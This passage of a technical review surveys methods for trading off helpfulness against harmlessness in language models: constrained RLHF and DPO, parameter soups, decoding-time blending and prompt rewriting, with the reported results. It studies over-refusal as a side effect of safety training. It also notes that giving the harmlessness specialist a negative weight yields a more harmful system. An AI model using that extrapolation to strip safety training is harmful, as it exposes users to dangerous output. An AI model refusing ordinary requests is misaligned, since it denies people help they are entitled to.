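None of these models dominates another, so all three are on the Pareto front. A has the highest weighted sum when the weight on helpfulness is above 0.56, and C does when it is below 0.56. No weight selects B, but a developer who maximizes helpfulness while requiring a harmlessness score of at least 60 gets B, because A scores below 60 and C is less helpful.

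On a graph of the two scores, B lies below the straight line between A and C. A front is convex if none of its models lies below a line between two others. On a convex front, each model has the highest weighted sum for at least one choice of weights.

Randomizing between A and C removes the dent. If a system answers 56% of requests with A and the rest with C, it averages 72.4 on helpfulness and 62 on harmlessness. This mixture is more helpful than B and equally harmless, so B is no longer on the front.

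Zhong and colleagues use the same idea to prove that weighted sums can recover the whole front over all possible policies. Any two policies can be averaged into a third, which gives each response the average of its probabilities under the two. The third policy's average reward and cost lie halfway between those of the first two. The proof treats the KL penalty as if it were linear too, which it is not. The conclusion still holds because the averaged policy's KL penalty is at most the average of the two penalties, so the averaged policy does at least as well as the proof requires. Therefore, no policy on the front can lie below a line between two others.

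The proof assumes that the network can represent every distribution over responses and that training finds the best policy for every choice of weights. Zhong and colleagues consider both assumptions easy to satisfy, but their result with the 11 separate models shows that the assumption about training can fail in practice.

### What if the network is too small?

A network that cannot represent every distribution may not be able to represent the mixture either. In *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning*, Hu, Xian and colleagues (2023) analyzed a simple case exactly. Their networks are linear and predict several quantities from the same input through one shared layer. If that layer has at least as many units as there are tasks, the network can do its best on every task at once, and the Pareto front is a single point. If it has fewer, the tasks compete for its capacity.

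With one shared unit, the achievable results form several curved surfaces that meet in valleys. A point in a valley can be Pareto-optimal and still have a lower weighted sum than points on the slopes around it, whatever the weights. Maximizing a weighted sum misses these points, which tend to be the ones that do reasonably well on every task.

The researchers confirmed this with data on the movements of a robot arm. They fitted a network with one shared unit to predict three forces, using 100,000 random choices of task weights. The solutions gathered near the corners and edges of the front, where the network does well on one or two tasks and badly on the rest. Two algorithms, which look for an update direction that improves every task, found balanced solutions in the middle.

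Hu and colleagues prove that weighted sums can miss part of the front, but their proof needs at least three tasks. For a network with one shared unit, they show that weighted sums reach the whole front if one can flip the signs of some tasks' best predictions so that no two tasks are negatively correlated. With two tasks, flipping one sign is always enough, so their result gives no example in which a weighted sum of only helpfulness and harmlessness misses part of the front. It does not rule out such a case for language models either, since these are nonlinear and much larger, and their objectives include a KL penalty.

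Even where the front has a dent, the usual form of constrained training may not reach the models in it, because the Lagrangian is a weighted sum at any fixed λ. In the example with Models A, B and C, suppose training always finds the best model for the current λ. While λ is below 0.8, A is best, but it breaks the limit of 60, so λ rises. Above 0.8, C is best and more than meets the limit, so λ falls. Training therefore alternates between A and C and never settles on B. The average over time can meet the limit exactly, although neither A nor C does.

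Other objectives can select B. Pandit and colleagues apply a fixed penalty only to the amount by which a policy breaks the limit. Model A falls 20 points short, so any penalty above 1.25 per point brings its total below 65 and leaves B with the highest value. The Tchebycheff rule, which minimizes the largest weighted shortfall from an ideal score, can also select B. If the ideal is 100 on both objectives and the weights are equal, the largest shortfall is 60 for A, 38 for B and 50 for C.

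If the fronts of real language models had large dents, the Tchebycheff rule should find models that a weighted sum misses. Zhong and colleagues tried both rules with DPO on two 7-billion-parameter models and measured the area below each front, scoring helpfulness and harmlessness by how accurately the models ranked pairs of responses. The areas were 0.322 and 0.337 with the weighted sum, and 0.317 and 0.334 with the Tchebycheff rule. Two small models are limited evidence, but these results show no sign that the weighted sum missed a useful part of the front.

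### How far can a network be from the ideal?

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment of Large Language Models with Constrained Learning*, bound how much a network's limited ability to represent policies can worsen the result. They define a parametrization gap, ν, such that for any policy, some setting of the network's parameters comes close to it on every prompt. The two policies' response probabilities differ by at most ν in total, and their KL divergences from the reference model also differ by at most ν.

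If no reward or constraint value exceeds M in size, the best constrained value that the network can reach and the lowest point of its own dual function differ by at most about

(M + β + M·λ)·ν

where λ is the optimal multiplier for a slightly stricter limit. The duality gap therefore shrinks in proportion to ν, and it can be larger when the limit is strict and λ is high. The trained policy's errors in reward and in meeting the limit shrink more slowly, in proportion to √ν.

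These bounds show that the ideal theory becomes accurate as networks become more flexible, but they may allow large errors at realistic values. If M is 10, β is 0.1, λ is 1 and ν is 0.01, the duality gap is at most about 0.2. If the variance of the cost is at most 25, the bound on the error in average cost is then √(2 · 250 · 0.2), or about 10, which is as large as M itself and so guarantees very little. Zhang and colleagues do not measure ν for a real model.

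Their practical remedy is to check the trained policy and correct λ. The method starts with the λ from Huang and colleagues' one-shot calculation. In each round it samples 64 responses from the current policy to each of 600 prompts, measures how much safer they are than the reference model's, adjusts λ, and trains for one more pass through the data. The one-shot method trained for the same number of passes with λ fixed.

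Both methods trained Alpaca-7B toward target safety gains of 3 to 9 points. The iterative method came closer to every target. The one-shot policies tended to fall short of low targets and overshoot high ones. The one-shot prediction was therefore less reliable here than Huang and colleagues had found over a lower range of margins.

The iterative policies were also more helpful at the same level of safety. A better λ cannot fully explain this, because changing λ only moves a network's optimum along its Pareto front, so at least some of the one-shot policies must have been below the front the network could reach. Retraining in rounds apparently improved the optimization itself, although the theory guarantees only a better choice of λ.

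The same method can handle more than one limit. Zhang and colleagues set 14 combinations of required improvements in harmlessness and humor, and generally met them. Helpfulness rose by 1.11 points when both targets were 0.2, but fell by 0.02 when both were 1.0. Automatic adjustment saves more work when there are several limits, because choosing the weights of a sum by hand requires searching every combination.

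### Constraints without reinforcement learning

Several methods use DPO-style losses to train toward the same ideal policy. DPO needs comparisons that reflect the combined score r − λC, but people have compared responses for helpfulness and for harmlessness separately.

Liu, Zheng and Sun's constrained DPO (C-DPO) relabels existing preference pairs with a reward model and a cost model. In the three-response example, the safe partial answer beats the harmful one 27% of the time with λ = 0, 57% with λ = 0.65, and 92% with λ = 1.74. C-DPO trains on the relabeled pairs, measures the new policy's average cost, adjusts λ and relabels them again. Huang and colleagues relabel pairs in the same way but only once, because they compute λ beforehand.

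Liu and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B with a limit of 0 on the average cost and compared it with the first-round Safe RLHF model.

| Model | Average reward | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 1.78 | 10.63 |
| DPO for helpfulness alone | 6.16 | 12.45 |
| Safe RLHF, first round | 0.39 | −11.64 |
| C-DPO, λ = 1 | 2.90 | −9.47 |
| C-DPO, λ = 0.4 | 4.26 | −0.58 |

The policy with λ = 0.4 had the highest reward of those that met the limit, but its costs had a standard deviation of 16.7, so many individual responses were probably still unsafe. The comparison with the Safe RLHF model is also inexact, because that model started from Alpaca-7B and was much safer than the limit required.

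Huang and colleagues also have a version that needs no reward or cost model. It trains one policy with DPO on the helpfulness comparisons and another on the harmlessness comparisons. Each policy then scores a response by the log of the ratio between its probability for that response and the reference model's. This version did slightly worse than the one with explicit reward and cost models, and they attribute the difference to imperfect training of the two policies.

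Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, remove one of these policies. Their method, PD-DPO, first trains a helpful policy π_r with ordinary DPO. The formula for the ideal policy then splits into two steps:

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β)·exp(−λC(x,y)/β) ∝ π_r(y|x)·exp(−λC(x,y)/β)

The ideal policy is the helpful policy with its harmful responses made less likely. For a harmlessness comparison in which y_m is more harmful than y_l, the loss simplifies to

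−log σ((β/λ)·[log(π(y_l|x)/π_r(y_l|x)) − log(π(y_m|x)/π_r(y_m|x))])

This is the ordinary DPO loss on the harmlessness data, with the helpful policy as the reference model and β/λ in place of β. So in the ideal case, training for helpfulness and then for harmlessness gives the same policy as training on the weighted sum.

The methods differ mainly in where the scores come from and when they choose λ.

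| Method | Source of the scores | Choice of λ | Networks to train, including scorers |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-DPO | Reward and cost models | Adjusted between rounds | 3 |
| One-shot, with scorers | Reward and safety models | Computed once | 3 |
| One-shot, preferences only | Two policies trained with DPO | Computed once | 3 |
| PD-DPO | One policy trained with DPO, plus harmlessness comparisons | Set by hand or adjusted between rounds | 2 |

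SafeDPO trains only one network, but it limits the cost of every response instead of the average.

Du and colleagues prove that PD-DPO comes close to the best constrained policy if the comparisons cover the possible responses well enough. The guarantee applies to a policy drawn at random from all the training rounds, not to the final policy. It also relies on asking several people whether each sampled response is safe. In their experiments, they either fixed λ at 1, 2, 3 or 4 or adjusted it with an existing cost model. Adjusting λ added less than an hour of training and produced a clearly better policy than fixing it at 2.

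On the PKU-SafeRLHF test prompts, fixed-weight PD-DPO with λ of at least 2 did better than SafeDPO and the preferences-only one-shot method, according to the first-round Safe RLHF scorers. It did worse than the final Safe RLHF model, which had three rounds of training. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, PD-DPO did better than all the other methods, including Safe RLHF.

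## Can separately trained models be blended to any balance?

Most of the methods so far fix the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness during training, so a developer who wants a different balance has to train again. Blending avoids this by training one model for helpfulness and another for harmlessness, then combining their parameters or their outputs in whatever proportion a product or user needs. Both approaches usually give a result between the two original models, but there is a general proof only for combining outputs, and retraining sometimes still works better.

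### Averaging the parameters

Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, start from one instruction-tuned model and train a separate copy on each reward. If θ_h stands for the parameters of the helpful copy and θ_s for those of the harmless one, the blended model has the parameters

θ = a·θ_h + (1 − a)·θ_s

where a is between 0 and 1. If a particular parameter is 0.30 in the helpful copy and 0.10 in the harmless one, a = 0.75 gives 0.25. The blend is an ordinary model of the same size, so it costs no more to run. The developer tries several values of a on some test prompts and keeps the best. Two training runs are enough for any number of balances.

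It isn't obvious that blending models by averaging their parameters should work, because a network's output is not a linear function of its parameters and the average of two good networks can be useless. The method relies on two working hypotheses.

One is linear mode connectivity, which says that for each reward R,

R(a·θ_h + (1 − a)·θ_s) ≥ a·R(θ_h) + (1 − a)·R(θ_s)

The blend scores at least as high as the weighted average of the two copies' scores. If the copies score 90 and 50 for helpfulness, an equal blend must score at least 70, which is the score from sending half of all requests to each copy at random.

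The other hypothesis is Pareto optimality. It says that as a goes from 0 to 1, the blends

{a·θ_h + (1 − a)·θ_s : 0 ≤ a ≤ 1}

cover the whole Pareto front of models that the same training procedure could produce.

Both hypotheses are plausible when the copies stay close to their shared start. Near its peak, a smooth reward looks like a dome, and the simplest dome falls away equally in every direction:

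R_h(θ) = R_h(θ_h) − η_h·‖θ − θ_h‖²

Here η_h is the steepness of the dome and ‖θ − θ_h‖ is the distance from its peak. If the harmlessness reward has the same shape with steepness η_s, the best parameters for the weighted sum w·R_h + (1 − w)·R_s are

θ* = [w·η_h·θ_h + (1 − w)·η_s·θ_s] / [w·η_h + (1 − w)·η_s]

This is an average of the two copies, so blending can reach it. But the right coefficient a does not always equal the weight w. If harmlessness falls away three times as steeply as helpfulness, the right blend for equally weighted rewards is one quarter the helpful copy and three quarters the harmless copy.

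Networks trained from scratch can end up so far apart that linear mode connectivity fails. Networks that start from the same pretrained weights stay closer together. Rame and colleagues worried that longer training might drive these networks apart, but the blends still worked well when they doubled the training time for news summarization and image captioning.

### How close do soups come to retraining?

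The main language experiments used LLaMA-7B, an open model from Meta, to write summaries. One reward favored completeness and the other factual accuracy. The researchers compared the blends with models retrained on weighted sums of the two rewards, and measured the area between each front and an ideal point, where a smaller area is better. On news articles the area was 0.367 for blending and 0.340 for retraining, and on Reddit posts it was 1.176 for blending and 1.186 for retraining. Blending therefore did about as well with two training runs as retraining did with a separate run for each weighting.

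These rewards conflict much less than helpfulness and harmlessness can. The team also trained conversational assistants, but the reward models in those experiments were all meant to measure whether an answer was adequate, and differed only in architecture and training. The assistant results therefore provide little evidence about requests where the most complete answer is also the most dangerous.

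Other experiments in the same work suggest that blending is harder when rewards conflict. Blending compared best with retraining when the rewards were similar. In image captioning, retraining did better when one of the two rewards was METEOR, a measure of how well a caption matches human-written ones. Training on METEOR lowered the scores on the other rewards. In image generation, results got worse when the team added a reward that favored avoiding explicit content but conflicted with image quality. Rame and colleagues expect less favorable results from fully antagonistic rewards, because training on them may push the copies further apart.

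### Multiplying the outputs

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, leave the parameters alone and combine the probabilities that the specialists give to each response. The rule follows from the formula for the ideal policy. With the same reference model and the same β, the two ideal specialists are

π_h(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)·exp(h(x,y)/β) and π_s(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)·exp(s(x,y)/β)

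Raise the first to the power w and the second to the power 1 − w, then multiply:

π_h^w · π_s^(1−w) ∝ π_ref^w · π_ref^(1−w) · exp(w·h/β) · exp((1−w)·s/β) = π_ref · exp([w·h + (1−w)·s]/β)

The two powers of π_ref multiply to π_ref because the exponents add to one. The normalizing sums are the same for every response to a prompt, so renormalizing removes them. The result is exactly the ideal policy for the weighted reward w·h + (1−w)·s. A developer with two ideal specialists could therefore get the ideal policy for any weights without further training.

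The three responses from the constrained training example show how this works. Let β be 1 and the harmlessness score be the negative of the cost.

| Response | Helpfulness specialist | Harmlessness specialist | Product, equal weights | Average of the probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.04 | 0.35 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Safe partial answer | 0.17 | 0.53 | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| Harmful full answer | 0.78 | 0.12 | 0.42 | 0.45 |

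The last column shows the probabilities from switching randomly between the specialists. Compared with random switching, the product gives more probability to the partial answer, which is not very unlikely under either specialist, and less to responses that one of them almost never gives.

The weights need not add up to one. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, derive the general rule, which includes the reference model:

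π* ∝ π_ref^(1 − w_h − w_s) · π_h^(w_h) · π_s^(w_s)

This rule can also reproduce constrained policies. In the earlier example, keeping the average cost at −0.8 required the reward r − 1.74C. The weights are then 1 for helpfulness and 1.74 for harmlessness, and the exponent on the reference model is −1.74.

### One token at a time

The rule is exact for whole responses, but normalizing the product over every possible response is impractical. Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so both methods apply the rule to the next token instead. They add the models' logits, the raw scores from which each model computes its probabilities, using the same weights.

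Multiplying token by token is only an approximation. Suppose that both answers in the example begin with "Sure" and the refusal begins with "Sorry". The helpfulness specialist starts with "Sure" 96% of the time and the harmlessness specialist 65% of the time. Multiplying token by token then gives the refusal a probability of 0.13 instead of the correct 0.17. Both specialists make "Sure" likely, but one usually continues with the harmful answer and the other with the safe one, and the calculation for the first token ignores this difference.

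Imperfect specialists add another error. Suppose each specialist's log-probabilities are within L of the ideal ones, and the trained and ideal specialists each have a KL divergence of at most C from the reference model, measured over the reference model's responses. Shi and colleagues prove that the product then falls short of the best penalized reward by at most 2·e^C·L. With L = 0.1, the bound is 0.54 if C is 1, but about 30 if C is 5. The bound therefore guarantees little when training has moved the specialists far from the reference model.

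Running two models for every token also roughly doubles the time and memory needed, though the extra memory is smaller if the specialists share most of their parameters and differ only in small added matrices. But the models can differ in size and need to share only a tokenizer, the component that divides text into tokens. Shi and colleagues combined a 7-billion-parameter coding model with two 13-billion-parameter chat models, one of them trained on Anthropic's comparisons. With three quarters of the weight on the coding model, the combination scored 45.1 on a programming test, up from 41.7 for the coding model alone, and 0.58 on a toxicity test, where lower is better, down from 5.

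### Why averaging parameters has no such proof

If training changes only a final linear layer, averaging the models' parameters gives the same logits as averaging their outputs. This is no longer true once training changes earlier layers. Shi and colleagues prove that for some networks and rewards, no average of the ideal specialists' parameters gives the best policy for the weighted reward.

Parameter averaging can also be fragile. In a transformer, the usual architecture for language models, attention layers determine how much each token affects another by multiplying a "query" by a "key". Reversing the signs of the parameters that produce both leaves their product unchanged, so the model behaves exactly as before. But averaging the changed model equally with the original sets those parameters to zero. When the researchers reversed the signs in the last two layers of one of two specialist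 models, parameter averaging became noticeably worse, while multiplying the models' outputs worked as well as before.

This shows that the result of averaging networks depends on how they compute their answers as well as on the answers themselves. It does not explain how soups perform in practice, because ordinary training from a shared start is unlikely to reverse signs in this way.

### Helpfulness, harmlessness and humor

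In a harder test than the summarization experiments, Shi and colleagues trained three Llama 2 7B specialists on prompts from Anthropic's data, with separate reward models for helpfulness, harmlessness and humor. The next table gives the specialists' scores and those of the equal-weight blends. The row for random switching and the last column are calculated from the reported scores.

| Model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Humor | Mean |
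|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness specialist | 1.91 | −1.15 | −0.44 | 0.11 |
| Harmlessness specialist | −0.83 | 1.62 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Humor specialist | −0.11 | 0.45 | 1.64 | 0.66 |
| Random switching | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| Averaged parameters | 0.49 | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| Multiplied outputs | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.44 |

The helpfulness specialist has the lowest harmlessness score and the harmlessness specialist has the lowest helpfulness score, so these rewards conflict. If linear mode connectivity held, the averaged model would score at least 0.31 for harmlessness and 0.60 for humor, but it scores 0.22 and 0.46.

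Shi and colleagues report that multiplying the models' outputs improves on averaging their parameters by 12.8%. The difference is 0.05 points, and a percentage means little for reward scores with no natural zero. Both blends also have a lower mean reward than the harmlessness and humor specialists. In theory, the ideal blend has the highest reward after subtracting the KL penalty, so those specialists can score higher only if they have moved further from the reference model. Imperfect training could also explain the result. The researchers could not measure the KL divergence of their blend, so the results do not show which explanation is right.

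The researchers tried ten sets of weights across the three rewards. Multiplying the models' outputs gave a higher weighted score than averaging their parameters for seven of the sets. Averaging scored higher for the other three, which all put at least 40% of the weight on helpfulness. When only two specialists were blended at a time, multiplying outputs did better for every pair. But retraining on the weighted reward beat both methods at balancing harmlessness with humor. In a separate experiment with Alpaca-7B and Safe RLHF's scorers, retraining also did slightly better than multiplying outputs.

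Liu and colleagues also found an advantage to mixing outputs rather than parameters, in a simpler blend of a single trained model with its own reference model. This blend has the same effect as changing β. On a summarization task, mixing the two models' logits closely matched retraining with a different β. On general chat questions, mixing logits did better than mixing parameters.

### Training on mixed rewards first

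Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bone Soups*, argue that the specialists themselves are the weak point, because each one trains on a single reward and ignores the other. They illustrate the problem with two adjustable parameters, x and y, and two rewards:

r₁ = −(x − 1)² − (y − 1)² and r₂ = −(x − 3)² − 4(y + 1)²

The best parameters for r₁ are (1, 1), and the best for r₂ are (3, −1). When the two rewards are weighted equally, the best parameters are (2, −0.6), where the mean reward is −2.60. Averaging the parameters that are best for each reward gives (2, 0), where the mean reward is −3.50.

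Choosing a better coefficient raises the mean reward, but not to the optimum. The best point on the straight line between the specialists is about (2.43, −0.43), with a mean reward of −2.86. The line misses the optimum because r₂ is four times as steep in y as in x, which violates the assumption that each reward falls equally in every direction.

Bone Soup therefore trains each copy on a mixture of the rewards. One copy might maximize 0.6·r₁ + 0.4·r₂ and the other 0.4·r₁ + 0.6·r₂. Their best parameters are about (1.8, −0.45) and (2.2, −0.71). Averaging these equally gives (2, −0.58), where the mean reward is −2.60, almost exactly the best possible.

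The method then has to convert a user's desired weights into blending coefficients. If one copy was trained on a 60/40 mixture and the other on 40/60, a user who wants 50/50 gets half of each. A user who wants 90/10 gets 2.5 times the first copy minus 1.5 times the second, because 2.5 × 0.6 − 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.9. Training the copies on more similar mixtures makes the middle of the front more accurate, but reaching the ends then requires extrapolating well beyond both copies. Xie and colleagues choose among mixtures of 60/40, 70/30 and 80/20 by training each for a fifth of the usual time.

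The experiments tested the method on Llama 2 7B with Anthropic's data and measured the area that each front covers, so a larger number is better.

| Method | Helpfulness and harmlessness | Helpfulness and humor |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged specialists | 1.06 | 1.12 |
| Multiplied outputs | 1.08 | 1.09 |
| Bone Soup | 1.24 | 1.24 |

Bone Soup did clearly better than either of the other blends. Part of its lead may come from an extra step, separate from mixing the rewards, that moves the merged model further from the starting model. All the judges were reward models or GPT-4, not people. In the table, multiplying outputs beat averaging by only 0.02 for helpfulness and harmlessness and did worse for helpfulness and humor, which weakens the case for multiplying.

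Xie and colleagues also compared Bone Soup with retraining for each balance, using a smaller model on a question-answering task. Bone Soup came close to retraining for one of three pairs of objectives and did better for the other two. As in the comparison with the shared model in *Panacea*, the retrained models cannot have been at their optimum if a blend beat them.

### Merging models or mixing data?

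A developer can also combine the training data instead of the rewards or the models. In *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) compared merging models with mixing data on helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, using DPO on two open instruction-tuned models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. For merging, they trained five versions of each model on different kinds of preference data. For mixing, they trained one model on a selection from all the data, chosen in three ways.

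RESM, a merging method proposed in the same paper, calculates how far each version has moved from the starting model in every layer and breaks this change into its main directions. It keeps the largest directions, adjusts them to reduce interference between versions, and adds them together.

The table shows the average percentage gain over the starting model across the three aims, and the results of the two tests that make up the harmlessness score. These tests measure how safe a model's responses are and how well it avoids over-refusal. Higher numbers are better on both.

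| Method | Llama: average gain | Llama: safety | Llama: avoiding over-refusal | Mistral: average gain | Mistral: safety | Mistral: avoiding over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | | 91.2 | 27.0 | | 78.1 | 74.7 |
| Best data mix | 10.16% | 92.1 | 50.1 | 1.53% | 81.9 | 75.3 |
| Rewarded soup | 9.60% | 90.9 | 50.1 | −0.16% | 81.4 | 72.5 |
| RESM | 14.97% | 89.9 | 69.3 | 3.36% | 84.3 | 80.3 |

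Yang and colleagues conclude that merging is a good alternative to mixing data, but their results depend heavily on the merging method. Of the 13 methods they tested, only RESM and the method they developed it from beat the best data mix on both Llama and Mistral. The plain soup did worse than the best mix on Llama and gained nothing overall on Mistral.

The large gain on Llama is also mostly a reduction in over-refusal. RESM raised the starting model's over-refusal score (higher is better) from 27.0 to 69.3 but lowered its safety score by 1.2 points. Yang and colleagues average the two scores and report a 35% improvement in harmlessness. The best data mix reduced over-refusal less than RESM did but improved safety. On Mistral, RESM improved both scores. A developer choosing between merging and mixing would therefore need to see the two scores separately.

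### Going beyond the trained models

The coefficient a can go outside the range 0 to 1. A value of 1.5 moves the parameters past the helpful copy by half the distance between the two copies. Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness vs Efficiency*, tested this on models that write programs. They trained several copies of the same starting model, mainly one with 32 billion parameters, using rewards that differed in strictness. The loosest reward required programs to pass only tests with small inputs, and the strictest required them to pass every test. With stricter rewards, fewer programs ran out of time or memory, but more gave wrong answers on hard problems. The share of problems solved stayed almost the same.

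Blending only a loose and a strict copy reproduced the whole trade-off that the separately trained copies had traced, and going past either copy extended it. For models that could run code while reasoning, the share of hard problems solved stayed nearly flat between the two copies and for half that distance beyond each. Much further out, models increasingly failed to produce a readable program, often because they ran out of tokens. The usable range was narrower for a 7-billion-parameter model.

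This is the clearest case in which two training runs replaced a whole series, but the conditions were favorable because the copies shared a starting point and tasks, and their rewards differed only in how many tests a program had to pass. Zheng and colleagues argue that extrapolating beyond the trained models makes sense only when the copies differ in one controlled respect. Helpful and harmless specialists usually differ in their data as well as their rewards. A smooth transition between them would also not show whether the two traits are separable, since blending changes both at once.

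Extrapolation can also make a model more dangerous. In the Alpaca-7B experiment, Shi and colleagues gave the harmlessness specialist a negative weight, which in theory rewards the policy for harm. The helpfulness specialist alone had a harmlessness score of −8.3. Multiplying the two specialists' outputs, with weights of 2 for helpfulness and −1 for harmlessness, lowered the score to −12.0, and weights of 5 and −4 lowered it to −14.9. Anyone with both specialists can therefore produce a more harmful system without further training. Averaging their parameters instead still gave readable text at 2 and −1, but from 3 and −2 onward the model repeated a single word.

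### Setting the balance without specialists

LARA, which Chittepu and colleagues published in 2026, chooses among several responses from a frozen model, so it does not need specialists. The balance can be changed without training by recalculating λ, the weight on the cost, from stored scores. The reward and cost models still need training, and both must score each of the several responses generated for every request.

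The theory behind λ applies to whole responses. Other methods steer the frozen model at every token by adding a reward score to each candidate token's log-probability. LARA can also supply the combined score for these methods, but then it no longer guarantees that the average cost stays within the limit. The difficulty is similar to that of multiplying outputs token by token, because the right probability for the next token depends on everything that could follow it.

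Steering by token also worked worse in practice. With Llama 3.2 3B, all three token-level methods made the model less helpful, according to the reward model used for evaluation. Two of them score unfinished responses inaccurately, one because its reward model was trained only on finished responses, and the other because it treats every beginning of a good response as good. The best of the three predicts the reward that the finished response will earn.

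When LARA chose among whole responses at the calculated λ of 0.6, the average cost met the limit. The responses chosen with λ = 0 were very harmful, and those chosen with λ = 2 were less helpful than at 0.6 and only slightly safer. GPT-4o-mini, used as a second judge, rated these settings almost the same. Its helpfulness and harmlessness ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the dedicated scorers, so it may have been rating general quality. But the dedicated scorers came from the same research project as the data LARA's own scorers were trained on, so their more favorable ratings are less independent. Safe RLHF had the best balance overall under both kinds of judge.

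LARA is also limited to responses the frozen model already produces. If only 5% of the model's responses to a certain attack are safe, a set of eight contains no safe response 66% of the time, and in those cases no value of λ can help. A specialist trained for harmlessness would make safe responses more common.

The next table compares the methods for two objectives. The training runs do not include those for reward and cost models.

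| Method | Training runs | Cost at use | Guarantee | Known failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining on a weighted sum | One for each balance | One model | Ideal policy, if training finds the optimum | Training can stop short of the optimum |
| Rewarded soup | Two | One model | None, except for rewards with simple shapes | Opposed rewards; specialists that are too far apart |
| Bone Soup | Two, plus short trials to choose the mixtures | One model | None | Balances near the ends require extrapolation |
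| Multiplied outputs | Two | Two models for every token | Ideal policy, for whole responses and ideal specialists | Errors from working token by token; negative weights increase harm |
| LARA | None | Several responses, each scored twice | Limit on average cost, for whole responses | Cannot help if the frozen model rarely responds safely |

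## Is the trade-off fixed?

Reweighting, constraining and blending let a developer choose a point on the Pareto front. Some researchers go further and claim to have moved the front, so that a model improves on one aim without getting worse on the other. The scope for such gains depends on the prompts, because helpfulness and harmlessness do not conflict in many of them.

### Which prompts carry the conflict?

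If cost has weight λ, the ideal policy is the one for the combined reward r − λC. Adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change the ideal policy. So if all the likely responses have the same cost, the cost term cancels, and the ideal policy is the same as for helpfulness alone. A request for a cake recipe, for example, should get the same answer whether λ is 0 or 100.

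When responses have different costs, only the difference between those costs matters. The next table uses invented scores and assumes that the reference model gives two responses equally often, the more useful one earns 1 extra point of reward, and β is 1.

| Request | Extra cost of the more useful response | Its probability at λ = 0 | Its probability at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cake recipe | 0 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
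| First aid for a burn | −3 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| How to steal a car | +3 | 0.73 | 0.12 |

Good advice about a burn is more useful and safer than bad advice, so the weight on cost makes the policy more helpful. The policy loses helpfulness only on the request about car theft. In general, the average reward on a prompt changes with λ at a rate of −Cov(r, C)/β, where the covariance is over the ideal policy's responses. Raising λ reduces helpfulness only where this covariance is positive, that is, where reward and cost tend to rise together.

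The argument uses the cost model's scores, which may differ from the true harm. If the cost model gives refusals a lower cost than other safe answers, it creates a conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness on prompts where there isn't one.

Real networks can also over-refuse where the ideal policy would not. The ideal policy sets the probabilities for each prompt separately, but a network uses the same parameters for all prompts. An update that makes refusal more likely after a request for bomb instructions can also make it more likely after a question about killing a computer process, unless the network has learned the difference from examples.

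Training for harmlessness alone would ideally leave answers to ordinary requests unchanged, since the possible answers are all about equally harmless. But in *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a Llama 3 model's win rate on general instructions fell from 50.0% to 35.9% after training only on safety comparisons. Some of this drop may come from refusals and some from worse answers. Better data or training could in principle recover it, whereas the sacrifice on the car theft request is built into the scores.

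### Rewriting the prompts

Huang and colleagues attribute the trade-off to training prompts that allow only one kind of reward. The model has no good way to be both safe and helpful when a request is purely harmful, and it learns nothing about safety from ordinary requests. On harmful requests, more than 30% of their starting model's responses got the lowest helpfulness score. This share hardly changed when they sampled 64 responses per prompt instead of 16.

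One would expect a stable share, since drawing more responses from the same model does not change how often it gives each kind. The training results are more informative. Training on both aims at once gave a helpfulness win rate of about 54%, whether the training pairs were chosen from 16 responses or 64.

Their method, Multi-Objective Reward Assimilation (MORA), rewrites the harmful prompts:

1. It selects safety prompts on which the model's average helpfulness is below 3.5 out of 5.
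2. It pairs each one with a random harmless request, and a language model writes four messages that contain both. One example asks how to get a neighbor's legally parked car towed and then asks about a technique in cognitive behavioral therapy.
3. The model being trained gives eight responses to each message. A safety classifier labels them safe or unsafe, and a reward model scores their quality.
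4. MORA drops messages whose responses are all safe or all unsafe. Of the rest, it keeps the one with the largest gap in quality between the best safe response and the worst unsafe one.
5. The model trains on that pair with DPO, with the safe response as the preferred one.

A good response to such a message answers the harmless part and declines the rest. The selection also favors pairs in which the safe response is better, so the training data contain less conflict than ordinary safety comparisons do.

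The team generated 5,856 of these examples and used them in place of the pure safety data. After training on both aims at once, the Llama 3 model gave harmless responses to 96.5% of prompts in AdvBench, a set of plainly harmful requests, and had a win rate of 79.1% on general instructions. DPO on the unmodified mixture reached 56.2% and 71.1%, and the closest competitor on harmlessness reached 95.0% and 69.1%. MORA also beat the strongest earlier method on both scores with a Mistral 7B model trained for helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness one at a time.

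These gains are large, but they do not show that MORA removed the conflict, because the harmlessness and helpfulness scores come from different prompts. An ideal policy could refuse everything in AdvBench and still answer general instructions as well as a helpful-only model, so the two scores need not trade off. MORA probably reduces the side effects of safety training by teaching the model to decline some requests without answering others less well. But a user who asks only how to get the car towed still gets less help if the model declines.

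The evaluation does not test for over-refusal, and the classifier Llama Guard 3 both selected the training pairs and graded harmlessness. Some of the gain in helpfulness may come from the extra practice the model gets at answering the ordinary requests inside the rewritten prompts. The order of training still affected the balance. The win rate was 73.2% with helpfulness training last and 64.4% with safety training last, while harmlessness stayed above 99% in both cases.

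### When the gradients clash

Other researchers keep the data and change how the model learns from them. The gradient of a loss is the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises the loss fastest, so training moves the parameters the opposite way. If the gradients for helpfulness and harmlessness point in partly opposite directions, a step that improves one aim can worsen the other. With weights w₁ and w₂, ordinary training follows the weighted gradient

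g₀ = w₁g₁ + w₂g₂

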